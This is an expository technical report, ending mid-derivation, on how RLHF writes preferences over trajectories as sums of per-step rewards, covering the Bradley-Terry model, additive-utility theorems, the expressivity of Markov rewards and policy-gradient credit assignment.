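# Writing a preference over trajectories as a sum of per-step rewards, and what the sum does to credit assignment

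## Trajectories, preferences and per-step rewards

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A reward is a number, and in the standard setting the task's designer writes a rule that produces one at every step. For many tasks, nobody knows how to write that rule. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people instead compare samples of the agent's behaviour, usually two at a time, and pick the better one. A reward function that predicts those choices then replaces the hand-written rule.

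A person giving a preference judges a whole stretch of behaviour at once, while most training algorithms work with a number for each step. The usual solution is the additive form, which assumes that the worth of the stretch equals a sum of per-step rewards.

### States, actions, returns and values

Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out the standard definitions. A state s describes the situation at one moment. An action a is what the agent does in that state, and a policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. Running the policy from start to finish yields a trajectory:

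τ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, sₙ)

A segment σ is any contiguous part of a trajectory, such as a short video clip. The definitions also apply to language models. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) defines the state as the prompt plus all the tokens (words or pieces of words) written so far, and the action as the next token. The trajectory is then the prompt with the complete response.

A per-step reward rₜ is a number attached to step t. It is a Markov reward if it depends only on the current state and action, R(sₜ, aₜ), and not on how the agent got there. The return of a trajectory adds the rewards up:

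R(τ) = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 1, the return is a plain sum.

Three more quantities describe the return to expect from a policy π. The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s if the agent follows π from there on. Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows π. The advantage is A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes as the benefit of taking a once and then returning to π, relative to following π all along. Since V is the average of Q over the policy's choices, the advantages in a state average to zero over those choices.

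Suppose a task has three steps, and the agent earns 1 for each step it does well and 0 for each it does badly. The return is the plain sum of these rewards, and the agent does each step well with probability 0.8, regardless of what happened before. The value at the start is 3 × 0.8 = 2.4. A good first step earns 1 and leaves an expected 1.6 to come, so its Q is 2.6 and its advantage is +0.2. A bad first step earns 0, so its Q is 1.6 and its advantage is −0.8.

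### From choices to scores: the Bradley-Terry model

To learn from comparisons one needs a model that links choices to scores. Nearly all of RLHF uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each item i a positive strength wᵢ and sets

P(i preferred to j) = wᵢ / (wᵢ + wⱼ).

Write uᵢ for the logarithm of wᵢ and call it the item's score. The model then amounts to the claim that the log-odds of preferring i to j equal uᵢ − uⱼ, or

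P(i preferred to j) = 1 / (1 + exp(uⱼ − uᵢ)).

This is the logistic function of the difference in scores. Equal scores give a 50% chance either way, a lead of 1 gives 73%, a lead of 2 gives 88% and a lead of 3 gives 95%.

The Bradley-Terry model is older than machine learning. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace it to Zermelo's 1928 work on chess and note that Bradley and Terry rediscovered it independently in 1952. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, explains that he came to it from sensory testing, where there is no natural measuring scale. In one of his worked examples, two judges compare roast pork from hogs fed three different diets.

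The model assumes that one score per item is enough to predict comparisons. Hamilton and colleagues collect several derivations of it, including one from the transitivity of odds, in which if i is a 3-to-1 favourite over j, and j is a 2-to-1 favourite over k, then i must be a 6-to-1 favourite over k. Real judges need not behave like this. Bradley reports that the model usually fitted his data from food technology and consumer testing, and that where it did not, one or more of the items often had a characteristic that the others lacked. Only differences in score affect the predictions, so adding the same constant to every score leaves them unchanged.

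The Bradley-Terry model gives each item, such as a pork roast, a single score and does not divide it among the item's parts. The reward models behind today's language models often do the same with responses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the canonical version, in which developers add a small output layer to a language model so that it produces a single number for a completed response, then train it to give the response that people chose a higher number than the one they rejected. Splitting that number into a sum of per-step terms is a further assumption that Bradley-Terry does not require.

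### The summed-reward loss of 2017

The modern practice of making both assumptions together goes back to Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Kaufmann and colleagues credit two groups, working independently in 2011, with the idea of learning from preferences between behaviours, but note that later authors often cite the 2017 paper as the seminal reference for RLHF. That paper's contribution was to make the idea work with deep neural networks, on simulated robots and Atari games.

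Three processes run at once in the method. A policy acts in the environment and a standard algorithm improves it. Pairs of segments from its behaviour go to a human, who marks one as better, calls a tie, or declares the pair impossible to compare. A neural network r̂ learns from the accumulated answers to assign a reward to each observation o and action a. (The notation has observations where the definitions above have states, since the agent may not see everything.) Write S(σ) for the sum of r̂(oₜ, aₜ) over the steps of a segment. This is the segment's partial return: it leaves out whatever came before or after the clip. The model of the human is then

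P(σ¹ preferred to σ²) = exp S(σ¹) / (exp S(σ¹) + exp S(σ²)),

which is Bradley-Terry with partial returns as the scores. Training minimizes the cross-entropy between these predictions and the human labels,

loss = −Σ [ μ(1) log P(σ¹ preferred to σ²) + μ(2) log P(σ² preferred to σ¹) ],

where the sum runs over all comparisons and μ records the answer: (1, 0) if the human chose the first segment, (0, 1) for the second, and (½, ½) for a tie. Pairs that the human could not compare drop out. If S(σ¹) exceeds S(σ²) by 1, the predicted probability is 0.73, and the pair adds 0.31 to the loss when the human agrees and 1.31 when the human does not. Reducing the loss on a disagreement means raising the summed reward of the preferred clip relative to the other, and the formula is indifferent as to which steps supply the rise.

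Christiano and colleagues did not discount rewards within a clip, which treats the human as indifferent to when things happen in it. They also assumed a 10% chance that the human answers at random, because people's error rate does not fall to zero even when one clip is far better.

The clips lasted 1.5 seconds for the robots, or 15 to 60 time steps depending on the task, and 1.7 seconds for Atari, or 25 time steps. The runs with human labels used 700 comparisons on each robotics task and 5,500 on each Atari game. People took three to five seconds on average to answer, so each task took between half an hour and five hours of human time. On all eight robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 labels nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. Results on Atari were mixed, and with human labels the agent never got past the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are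 hard to follow. A simulated one-legged robot also learned to do backflips, a behaviour with no existing reward function, from 900 comparisons collected in under an hour.

The instructions to the human judges fit the idea of a partial return quite closely. The robotics guide included the instruction "Only decide on events you actually witness in the clip," and the Atari guide included a similar one not to worry about how the agent got into its situation. For one task, in which a robot arm reaches for a target, the guide also specified how to weigh different moments in a clip. An arm that is near the target for a while and far from it for a while counts as worse than one that stays at an intermediate distance throughout. A sum can express that rule if the penalty for being far away grows faster than the distance. It is more doubtful that people add up steps without such guidance. The experiments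 succeeded, which is evidence that a summed model of clip judgements was good enough to train on when the clips were under two seconds long and the judges had been coached.

### Why a sum was convenient

Standard reinforcement learning maximizes the expected return, which is a sum of per-step rewards. Christiano and colleagues point out that once r̂ supplies a reward at each step, the problem is a traditional reinforcement learning problem, and any suitable algorithm can be used. They used two existing algorithms, one for each domain, with almost no change to the usual settings.

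The sum also lets judgements about short clips apply to longer behaviour. Nobody in the experiments compared whole games of Pong, but the agent had to play them. A score for a whole clip would not by itself have been enough to work out the value of a game lasting several minutes, whereas per-step rewards learned from 25-step clips can be added up over a trajectory of any length. The sum can also be split at any moment into the reward the agent has already collected and the reward still to come, so a value function that counts only future reward can guide the next action.

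Kaufmann and colleagues observe that the fitting procedure evaluates the learned reward by how well it compares trajectories, while the agent uses it to choose actions, and that this discrepancy can lead to suboptimal policies. For example, adding a constant to the reward at every step doesn't affect comparisons between clips of equal length, so the constant can't be determined from the labels. But in a task where the agent can end the episode early, the constant changes whether continuing is worthwhile. In the 2017 experiments all episodes had effectively the same length, and the researchers simply shifted the learned rewards to an average of zero.

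### Eight trajectories under three rules

The table lists all eight possible trajectories of the three-step task, where 110 means two good steps followed by a bad one. An aggregation rule combines the scores of the three steps into one trajectory score. The all-success rule multiplies them, so a trajectory scores 1 only if every step is good.

| Trajectory | Sum | All-success rule (product) | Minimum |
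|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 001 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 010 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 011 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 101 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 110 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 111 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The product and the minimum are equal here because every score is 0 or 1, so each equals 1 exactly when no step is 0. With graded scores, they can rank trajectories differently. A trajectory with step scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9 has a product of 0.729 and a minimum of 0.9, while one with scores of 1, 1 and 0.8 has a product and a minimum of 0.8. The product therefore favours the second trajectory, and the minimum favours the first.

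The sum gives 110 a score of 2 and 100 a score of 1, while the all-success rule gives both 0. If the steps are three errands, 110 is plainly better because the agent ran two errands instead of one. If they are three steps of a proof, both trajectories leave the proof incomplete, so the tie is right. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a judge who adds the step rewards will choose 110 over 100 about 73% of the time, and a judge who applies the all-success rule will choose it half the time. Both judges will choose 111 over 110 about 73% of the time.

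The example also shows how much the additive form rules out. Eight trajectories make 28 pairs, so describing a judge whose preferences follow no consistent pattern takes 28 separate probabilities. Bradley-Terry reduces this to 7 free numbers, one score per trajectory minus one, because adding the same constant to every score changes none of the probabilities. If each step's reward depends only on which step it is and whether the agent did it well, summing the rewards leaves 3 free numbers, which are the differences in reward between doing each step well and doing it badly.

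### One verdict, three steps

Suppose the agent finishes the task and the judge returns a single verdict. The record shows what the agent did at each step, but the zeros and ones in the table are hidden. Credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each step contributed to the outcome. If the verdict is a total of 2, one step was bad, and it could be any of the three. If the verdict is a failure under the all-success rule, seven of the eight trajectories would have produced it.

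Even when every step's 0 or 1 is known, a step's contribution depends on the rule that combines them. Changing the second step from bad to good always adds 1 under the sum, whatever the other steps were. Under the all-success rule, the same change turns 101 from a failure into a success but leaves 100 a failure. Zhang makes the general point that credit is a contrast between the action taken and an alternative, given a way of continuing afterwards, and that different alternatives or continuations define different quantities.

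A crude solution is to give every step the same credit. Zhang notes that GRPO and REINFORCE, two widely used training algorithms, do this for language models when they assign the same advantage to every token of a response. In the trajectory 011 under the all-success rule, the two good steps then get the same penalty as the bad one. Such errors can average out over many trajectories, and Zhang acknowledges that the method works for shorter responses. But a response to a hard competition math problem can exceed 30,000 tokens, and an agent that browses the web or repairs software may take 10 to 100 turns and use several hundred thousand tokens. In both cases, the whole trajectory is judged only once, at the end.

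When can a preference over whole trajectories be written as a sum of per-step rewards, and do people's judgements have that form? If they do, what can a training algorithm safely ignore, and to what extent do judgements of whole trajectories determine the per-step rewards? If they don't, what goes wrong when an algorithm sums per-step rewards anyway, and how many more labels does it take to learn the true preference rule?

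## When a preference over trajectories can be written as a sum

People can mean three things when they say that a preference over trajectories is a sum of per-step rewards, which this report calls an additive ranking, an additive expectation and additive log-odds. In an additive ranking, a judge prefers one fixed trajectory to another exactly when its rewards add up to more. An additive expectation concerns choices under risk, where the judge prefers whichever lottery over trajectories has the higher expected sum. With additive log-odds, the log-odds of choosing one trajectory over another equal its sum of rewards minus the other's, as in the Bradley-Terry model with summed rewards.

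In *Topological Methods in Cardinal Utility Theory* (1959), the economist Debreu studied three problems together: options made up of independent parts, options that are lotteries, and choices that are themselves random.

Additive expectation and additive log-odds each imply an additive ranking, but a judge can have an additive ranking without either. For example, a judge of the three-step task might score a trajectory by the square of its number of good steps, so that 0, 1, 2 and 3 good steps score 0, 1, 4 and 9. This judge ranks the eight trajectories in the same order as the plain sum. But the judge values an even chance of 111 or 000 at 4.5 and an even chance of 110 or 001 at 2.5, although both have an expected sum of 1.5. If the log-odds of choosing one trajectory over another equal the difference in their scores, the judge picks 100 over 000 about 73% of the time and 111 over 110 more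 than 99% of the time. Under a plain sum, both figures would be about 73%.

The summed-reward method of Christiano and colleagues fits rewards by treating the log-odds of a preference as additive over steps, then trains the agent to maximize the expected sum. But people who compare two recorded clips aren't choosing between lotteries, so their answers aren't direct evidence that the agent should maximize that expectation. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) defines one ordering over trajectories and a separate one over probability distributions of trajectories. In one of its examples, the agent can succeed, sit idle or crash, and a lottery gives either success or a crash. If we know only that success is better than idling and idling is better than crashing, we can't tell whether the lottery is better than idling.

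### Ranking fixed trajectories

A ranking of trajectories can be written as a sum only if the steps do not interact. Replacing one step with another changes the sum by the same amount whatever the other steps are, so a judge who prefers the replacement in one context must prefer it in every context. Economists call the general condition preferential independence. It also applies to groups of steps. When two trajectories share some steps, the judge's ranking of the two must not depend on what those shared steps are.

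Debreu's theorem, which appeared in print in 1960, gives circumstances in which independence is enough. Suppose a trajectory has n steps, every combination of step values is possible, and the values at each step form a connected space, such as an interval of numbers. (The space must also be separable, a technical condition that intervals meet.) The judge can compare any two trajectories, the comparisons are transitive, and they are continuous, so that tiny changes to two trajectories never reverse a strict preference between them. Call a step essential if it makes a difference to at least one comparison. If at least three steps are essential and every group of steps is independent of the rest, there are functions u₁, …, uₙ such that the judge ranks trajectories by

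u₁(x₁) + u₂(x₂) + … + uₙ(xₙ).

These functions are unique except that one can add a constant to any of them, or multiply them all by the same positive number.

With only two essential steps, independence is too weak to guarantee an additive ranking, because any judge who always prefers a higher score at either step satisfies it. For example, a judge who values step scores x and y at x + y + xy² is indifferent between (1, 1) and (0, 3), both worth 3, and between (0, 5) and (2, 1), both worth 5. If the ranking were additive, adding these two equations and cancelling the common terms would show that (1, 5) and (2, 3) are equally good, but the judge values the first at 31 and the second at 23. The extra condition for two steps, called the Thomsen condition, rules this out by requiring the third tie to hold whenever the first two do. It is named after G. Thomsen, whose result about families of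 parallel lines in a plane is the mathematical core of Debreu's paper.

The all-success rule fails independence, since 111 beats 011 but 101 and 001 tie at 0. Independence is necessary for a sum on any set of values, so the rule can't be written as one. Even if the rule satisfied independence, that might not guarantee a sum, because Debreu's theorem requires a connected space and the 0-or-1 scores don't form one. Wakker (1988), in *The Algebraic versus the Topological Approach to Additive Representations*, generalizes the theorem but still assumes connected spaces, and argues that an algebraic approach is preferable to the topological one.

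The plain sum still comes close to the all-success rule. Both rank 111 above the seven failures, but the sum also ranks some failures above others, in 15 of the 21 pairs that the rule leaves tied. This may be harmless when the trajectories are fixed, but it is harmful when there is risk. An agent that always produces 110 gets a sum of 2, while an agent with an even chance of producing 111 or 000 averages 1.5. The sum therefore ranks an agent that never succeeds above one that succeeds half the time.

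Debreu's other assumption, that every combination of step values is possible, rarely holds for trajectories. An agent in a maze can't be at the entrance at one step and at the exit at the next. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) make this point about earlier additive theorems in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* and say this is why they needed stronger axioms.

A sum can also be easier to find when some combinations of steps never occur. Suppose the three-step task ends at the first bad step. The only possible trajectories are then 0, 10, 110 and 111, so the ones that made independence fail, such as 011, no longer occur. The all-success rule can now be written as a sum, with a reward of 1 for a good third step and 0 for everything else, because a trajectory reaches the third step only if the first two were good.

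### Where a constant discount comes from

Debreu's theorem allows a different function at every step. Reinforcement learning normally uses one reward function throughout and multiplies later rewards by powers of a constant γ, which takes a further condition. Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, studied it for consumption over an infinite future and called it stationarity. If two programs share the same first period, deleting that period and moving everything else forward must not change which program is better. In the notation of *The Koopmans Axiomatization*, where C₁ is consumption in the first period and ₂C is the rest of the program,

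S(C₁, ₂C) ≥ S(C₁, ₂C′) if and only if S(₂C) ≥ S(₂C′).

If a ranking is already additive, with terms u₁, u₂, u₃ and so on, stationarity makes it a discounted sum, though stationarity alone does not make a ranking additive. Stationarity means that the terms u₂, u₃, … rank streams in the same way as u₁, u₂, …. Additive terms are unique up to a common factor and added constants, so, constants aside, u₂ must equal γu₁, u₃ must equal γu₂, and so on with the same γ. Writing u for u₁, the sum is u(c₁) + γu(c₂) + γ²u(c₃) + …. Koopmans showed that his postulates, which don't mention impatience, imply it for at least some broad classes of programs. Impatience is a preference for having good things sooner, and economists had usually treated it as a fact of psychology.

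The all-success rule is not stationary either. The trajectories 011 and 000 start with the same bad step and tie at 0, but removing that step leaves 11, which is a success, and 00, which is a failure.

### Ranking lotteries over trajectories

An agent usually can't be sure which trajectory its actions will produce, so a preference that guides its choices has to cover lotteries. The standard theory, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, has four axioms. A judge can compare any two lotteries (completeness), and the comparisons contain no cycles (transitivity). If the judge prefers lottery A to lottery B, the judge also prefers a coin flip between A and C to the same coin flip between B and C (independence). If A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B (continuity). A judge satisfies all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function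 u such that the judge always prefers the lottery with the higher expected u. The function is unique except for its zero point and unit.

This independence axiom concerns mixtures of lotteries and is different from the independence of steps in Debreu's theorem. The all-success rule satisfies all four axioms because its expected score is the probability that every step is good. Expected-utility theory therefore assigns a number to each trajectory but does not establish whether that number can be written as a sum of per-step rewards.

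Peter Fishburn published the extra condition for a sum in 1965. It is that the judge cares only about the marginal distribution of each step, which gives the chance of each value at that step and ignores how the steps go together. The condition is necessary because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, and each of those depends on one step alone. To see why it is sufficient when every combination of values is possible, take two steps and pick a reference value 0 for each. An even chance of (x, y) or (0, 0) has the same marginals as an even chance of (x, 0) or (0, y). If the judge is indifferent between these lotteries, then

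u(x, y) + u(0, 0) = u(x, 0) + u(0, y).

With u(0, 0) set to 0, u(x, y) is a term for the first step plus a term for the second.

The all-success rule fails this condition. Suppose the third step is always good. A fair lottery over (1, 1) and (0, 0) for the first two steps makes each of them good half the time, and so does a fair lottery over (1, 0) and (0, 1). Under the all-success rule, the first lottery is worth 0.5 and the second is worth 0, because a trajectory has value only if every step is good.

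Ranking fixed trajectories by the product of their positive scores is equivalent to ranking them by a sum, because the logarithm turns the product into a sum and preserves order. (This fails for a score of 0, whose logarithm is minus infinity.) Under risk, taking logarithms can change which option is chosen. Compare a sure (4, 4) with an even chance of (1, 1) or (9, 9). The sure trajectory has a product of 16, and the gamble has an expected product of (1 + 81)/2 = 41, so a judge who maximizes the expected product takes the gamble. The sum of natural logarithms is 2.77 for the sure trajectory and 2.20 in expectation for the gamble, so an agent trained on the logarithms takes the sure trajectory. Only a change of zero point or unit preserves every choice between lotteries, and the logarithm changes more than that.

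Taking logarithms can still be right when the log-odds of a judge's choices are additive. Suppose a judge chooses according to the Bradley-Terry model, and each trajectory's strength is the product of its per-step values. This judge picks (4, 4) over (1, 1) with odds of 16 to 1. Bradley-Terry scores are the logarithms of the strengths, so they are exact sums over steps, and a summed reward model can fit the judge's labels perfectly. But if the judge also wants the highest expected product, an agent that maximizes the expected sum of the fitted rewards will take too few risks, and more comparisons of fixed trajectories would not reveal the error.

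Megiddo (2023), in *Remarks on Utility in Repeated Bets*, argues that additive stage utilities, a standard assumption in the theory of repeated games, are inconsistent with von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory when the stages are bets for money. Suppose two bets each pay $100 or nothing with equal chances. If they always win or lose together, the total is $200 or $0, and if exactly one of them always wins, the total is $100. Each bet has the same odds in both cases, so a sum of per-bet utilities has the same expected value. But someone who is risk-averse about total winnings prefers the certain $100, because a second $100 is worth less to them once they have the first. The same problem arises for trajectories whose steps all contribute to the same quantity, such as a balance, a temperature or a reader's patience.

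### Rewards that depend only on the state and action

Reinforcement learning usually also requires the rewards to be Markov. Richard Sutton's 2004 reward hypothesis is that everything people mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximizing the expected sum of a scalar reward. Whether this is true depends on what counts as a goal, and several papers have tried to find the exact conditions under which it holds.

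*Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) starts from preferences over prospects, each consisting of a starting state and a policy to follow from there. It avoids preferences over trajectories alone because they are ambiguous. A trajectory records what happened but not what could have happened, so it is unclear whether a judge should mark down a driver who took a terrible risk but arrived safely.

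Pitis has seven axioms. Four are versions of von Neumann and Morgenstern's. The remaining three are that the agent is indifferent between policies that produce identical behaviour, that its plans for later steps agree with its preferences once it has acted, and that the distant future eventually stops mattering. It follows that the utility of taking action a in state s and then following a policy Π has the form

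U(s, a, Π) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) · E[U(s′, Π)],

where s′ is the next state. The usual constant γ has become a factor Γ that depends on the state and action. It can even exceed 1 at some steps, provided there is discounting in the long run.

In Pitis's main example, an agent walks forever along a cliff with a low, a middle and a high path, worth 100, 0 and 50. It can jump down a level but can't climb back up, and Pitis also assigns utilities to some routes with jumps. With a constant γ of 0.9, the rewards that match the best behaviour give two of the three paths utilities of −30 and −20, which reverses their order. No other constant discount below 1 works. Pitis also proves that for every preference that satisfies the axioms and has an optimal policy, an ordinary reward function with a constant discount makes that policy optimal and gives it the right value, but it may still rank worse policies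 in the wrong order. This is a serious limitation for learning from comparisons, since people compare a lot of mediocre behaviour before an agent performs well.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh work with lotteries over finite trajectories and add one axiom at a time to von Neumann and Morgenstern's four. Their memorylessness axiom is that a judge who prefers one continuation to another from some state still prefers it however the agent reached that state. This gives the recursion

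u(t·τ) = r(t) + m(t) · u(τ),

where t is a transition (a state, an action and the next state), τ is whatever follows, r is a reward and m is a positive multiplier. It is not yet a sum. Suppose a route has two legs, with a better and a worse option on each. Memorylessness guarantees that the better second leg is preferable after either first leg. It doesn't guarantee that two better legs beat two worse ones, because the better first leg may have a small multiplier that shrinks the value of everything after it.

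To get a plain sum, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh need a stronger axiom, which they call additivity. The key step in their proof is that an even chance of "t followed by τ" or nothing must be as good as an even chance of t alone or τ alone. Each lottery contains t half the time and τ half the time, so this is Fishburn's idea applied to sequences. Inserting the recursion gives r(t) + m(t)u(τ) = r(t) + u(τ), so m(t) = 1. The usual constant discount fits too, because an agent can treat γ as the chance that the episode continues after each step. A still stronger axiom covers goals such as winning at chess, where only the final position counts (unlike in gymnastics or diving). The utility is then φ(end) − φ(start) for some function φ of the state.

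Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, combine these lines of work in a single additional axiom, temporal γ-indifference. For each transition t there is a discount γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that putting t in front of two histories multiplies the difference in value between them by γ(t). Stated without utilities, the judge is indifferent between a lottery over t·A and B and a lottery over t·B and A, with weights 1/(1 + γ(t)) and γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)) in both cases. Together with von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms, this condition holds if and only if there is a Markov reward r with

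u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h).

The reward is unique up to multiplication by a positive constant. If γ(t) is 1 for every transition, the utility is a plain sum of rewards and, given the other four axioms, the axiom is equivalent to Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh's additivity.

With a variable discount, the recursion can represent rules that are not plain sums, such as a product of step scores minus 1. Subtracting 1 makes the empty trajectory worth 0. A step with score s then has reward s − 1 and multiplier s. For the trajectory (4, 4), the recursion gives 3 + 4 × 3 = 15, which equals 4 × 4 − 1.

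| Aggregation rule | Reward at a step with score s | Multiplier on what follows |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | s | 1 |
| Product | s − 1 | s |
| All-success rule, good step | 0 | 1 |
| All-success rule, bad step | −1 | 0 |
| Minimum | none fits | none fits |

The all-success rule therefore satisfies the axioms of Bowling and colleagues. The agent loses 1 at its first bad step, and a discount of 0 cancels everything afterwards. The rule violates Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh's version of memorylessness, because a judge who prefers 11 to 00 becomes indifferent between them after a bad step. Products with scores above 1 satisfy memorylessness but need larger multipliers than Bowling and colleagues allow. The minimum fits neither scheme. After a step with a score of 0.5, continuations with minima of 0.9 and 0.6 become equally good, while continuations with minima of 0.4 and 0.3 stay as far apart as before,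 so no single multiplier works.

In practice, methods for learning from preferences usually fit a plain sum or use one constant discount, so to use the all-success row of the table, a developer would have to learn the discounts along with the rewards, or know in advance that a bad step should end the episode.

### A task that no Markov reward expresses

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) consider a designer who must convey a task to a learning agent through a Markov reward. The task can be a set of acceptable policies, a partial ordering of policies, or a partial ordering of trajectories of fixed length. For each of these three types, they prove that some environments have tasks that no Markov reward can convey.

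One of their examples resembles the logical operation XOR. An agent can go left or right in each of two states, A and B, and should choose a different action in each. Among trajectories that visit A and then B, left-right and right-left should therefore beat left-left and right-right. For left-right to beat left-left, the reward in B must be higher for going right than for going left. For right-left to beat right-right, it must be higher for going left. No reward function satisfies both conditions, and a discount doesn't help because it multiplies both rewards in B by the same number.

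The task "always move in the same direction" on a grid fails for a similar reason if the state is only the agent's position. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives the general rule that a set of policies can be exactly the optimal set for some Markov reward only if it can be described by listing the permitted actions in each state separately. If always going left and always going up are both optimal, then so is going left in some cells and up in others. For the same reason, no Markov reward makes it uniquely optimal to play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability.

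Abel and colleagues also measured how common such failures are. In each setting, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for small environments, most with four states and three actions, and checked whether a Markov reward could make exactly those policies optimal. In nearly every setting, some of the sets could not be expressed. The share of expressible sets fell as the acceptable policies differed more from one another. These tasks were random, and the tasks people care about are presumably more orderly.

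If an environment is finite and the designer knows it completely, a linear program can quickly determine whether a task is expressible in it. Each requirement that one trajectory be preferred to another is a linear inequality in the unknown rewards, so the program either finds suitable rewards or shows that none exist. However, Abel and colleagues prove that a task may be expressible in each of several environments even though no single reward function expresses it in all of them.

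Bowling and colleagues reply that the XOR task violates their axiom of temporal γ-indifference, since whether going right in B is good depends on what happened in A. Another counterexample relies on a preference between two policies that differ only in a state the agent never reaches. Bowling and colleagues exclude such preferences from the start, because they take goals to be about outcomes. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) instead replaces the single reward with several. This makes every set of deterministic policies expressible, but the designer no longer has the single number that most training algorithms maximize.

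### Putting the history into the state

The preference in the XOR task can be written as a sum of per-step rewards if the state includes the agent's previous action. State B then splits into "B after left" and "B after right", and in each the agent is rewarded for choosing the other action. On the grid, adding the direction of the first move to the state is enough.

If the state contains the whole history, any score of trajectories at all is a sum of Markov rewards. One can give a reward of 0 at every step except the last and the full score there. Bowling and colleagues note a version that spreads the score out. For a utility u defined on partial histories as well as complete ones, the reward for adding transition t to history h is

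r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h).

Summing these differences cancels every intermediate value and leaves the final utility minus the utility of the empty history, which one can set to 0. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) proves the same identity for language models, with each term depending on an internal representation of the text so far.

A preference therefore cannot be written as a sum of per-step rewards only when the rewards are limited to a state that leaves out relevant information. For example, the all-success rule is not a sum if each reward depends only on the current step, but it is a sum if each reward can also depend on whether an earlier step was bad.

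A larger state requires more reward values. In the three-step task, rewards that depend only on the current step involve 3 free numbers. Rewards that depend on the whole history involve 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 separate values, more than comparisons of eight trajectories can determine, and in a 20-step task there are about two million. Abel and colleagues cite this growth as a reason to doubt that history-based rewards are a reasonable target for learning. Bowling and colleagues add that an agent with limited memory may be unable to compute them.

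Most tasks need much less than the full history, and Pitis shows how to work out what to keep. Two histories count as the same internal state if they end in the same environment state and the agent would rank all future policies identically after either one. For a plain sum, the past never affects that ranking, so the agent needs to remember nothing beyond the environment state. For the all-success rule, one extra bit is enough to record whether any step has been bad. With that bit in the state, the rule is a plain undiscounted sum in which a good third step earns 1 if no earlier step was bad. Someone has to know that this bit is relevant or collect enough labels to discover it.

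Reward machines apply the same idea. A reward machine has a handful of internal states, which change as events occur and determine the current reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes them as keeping just enough memory to make a history-dependent reward Markov, so that standard algorithms work. In a mining example, the final reward is 1 if the agent has collected gold and 1.1 if it has collected platinum. Ordinary reward machines can't represent noisy rewards, which the paper's stochastic version is designed to handle.

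Some preferences can't be written as an expected sum even with unlimited memory, because they violate von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms for lotteries over whole histories. Bowling and colleagues discuss goals with a constraint, such as maximizing one expected payoff while keeping the average of another quantity above a limit. Mixing a lottery that breaks the limit with a safe alternative can make it acceptable, and this can reverse a preference that the independence axiom requires to stay the same. Absolute priorities violate continuity instead. If any reduction in the chance of an accident outweighs any gain in speed, no probability makes the two balance. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) develops a theory for such cases, with a list of rewards that the agent compares in order of priority. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) objects to completeness, on the grounds that a scalar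 reward can't represent incomparable goals. The objection applies to any method that assigns one number to each trajectory, whether or not the number is a sum.

For language models, the usual state already contains the whole history, so any score of complete responses can be written as a sum of Markov rewards. The Markov condition restricts the possible scores when the developer chooses a scorer that receives only part of the history, for example one that reads each reasoning step without the steps before it. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) points out that what rewards can express is only one question about them, and that much of their history has more to do with the computation they make possible. A reward that is zero for every token but the last can express any preference over responses that has a utility function, but it doesn't help the training algorithm find which of 30,000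 tokens contained the mistake.

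## What a baseline must predict with and without a sum

Most algorithms that train a policy on trajectory scores use the policy gradient. They sample trajectories, estimate which small change to the policy would raise the expected score, and make that change. The estimate is noisy because a trajectory can contain both good and bad actions. To reduce the noise, the algorithms subtract a prediction of the score, called a baseline. If the score is a sum of Markov rewards, the baseline only has to predict future reward from the current state. For other scores, a good prediction may also depend on earlier steps in the trajectory.

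### The policy gradient for any score

Let θ be the policy's adjustable parameters, such as the weights of a neural network, and let S(τ) be the score of trajectory τ, whatever rule produces it. The expected score is

J(θ) = Σ P(τ) S(τ),

where the sum runs over all possible trajectories. Changing θ changes the probabilities P(τ) but not the scores. Since the gradient of P(τ) equals P(τ) times the gradient of log P(τ),

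∇J = E[ S(τ) ∇log P(τ) ].

P(τ) is a product of the policy's probability for each action and the environment's probabilities for the starting state and every later state. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the environment's terms vanish on differentiation because they don't depend on θ. Write gₜ for ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ), the direction in which to move θ to make the action at step t more likely. (Statisticians call gₜ the score function, which has nothing to do with the trajectory's score.) For a trajectory of n steps,

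∇J = E[ S(τ) (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ) ].

The REINFORCE estimator replaces the expectation in the policy gradient with an average over sampled trajectories. It works equally well whether the trajectory's score is a sum, a product, a minimum or a rating out of ten.

A single identity explains why baselines are possible. Hold the past fixed and average gₜ over the policy's choice of action:

E[gₜ | past] = Σₐ π(a | sₜ) ∇log π(a | sₜ) = Σₐ ∇π(a | sₜ) = ∇1 = 0.

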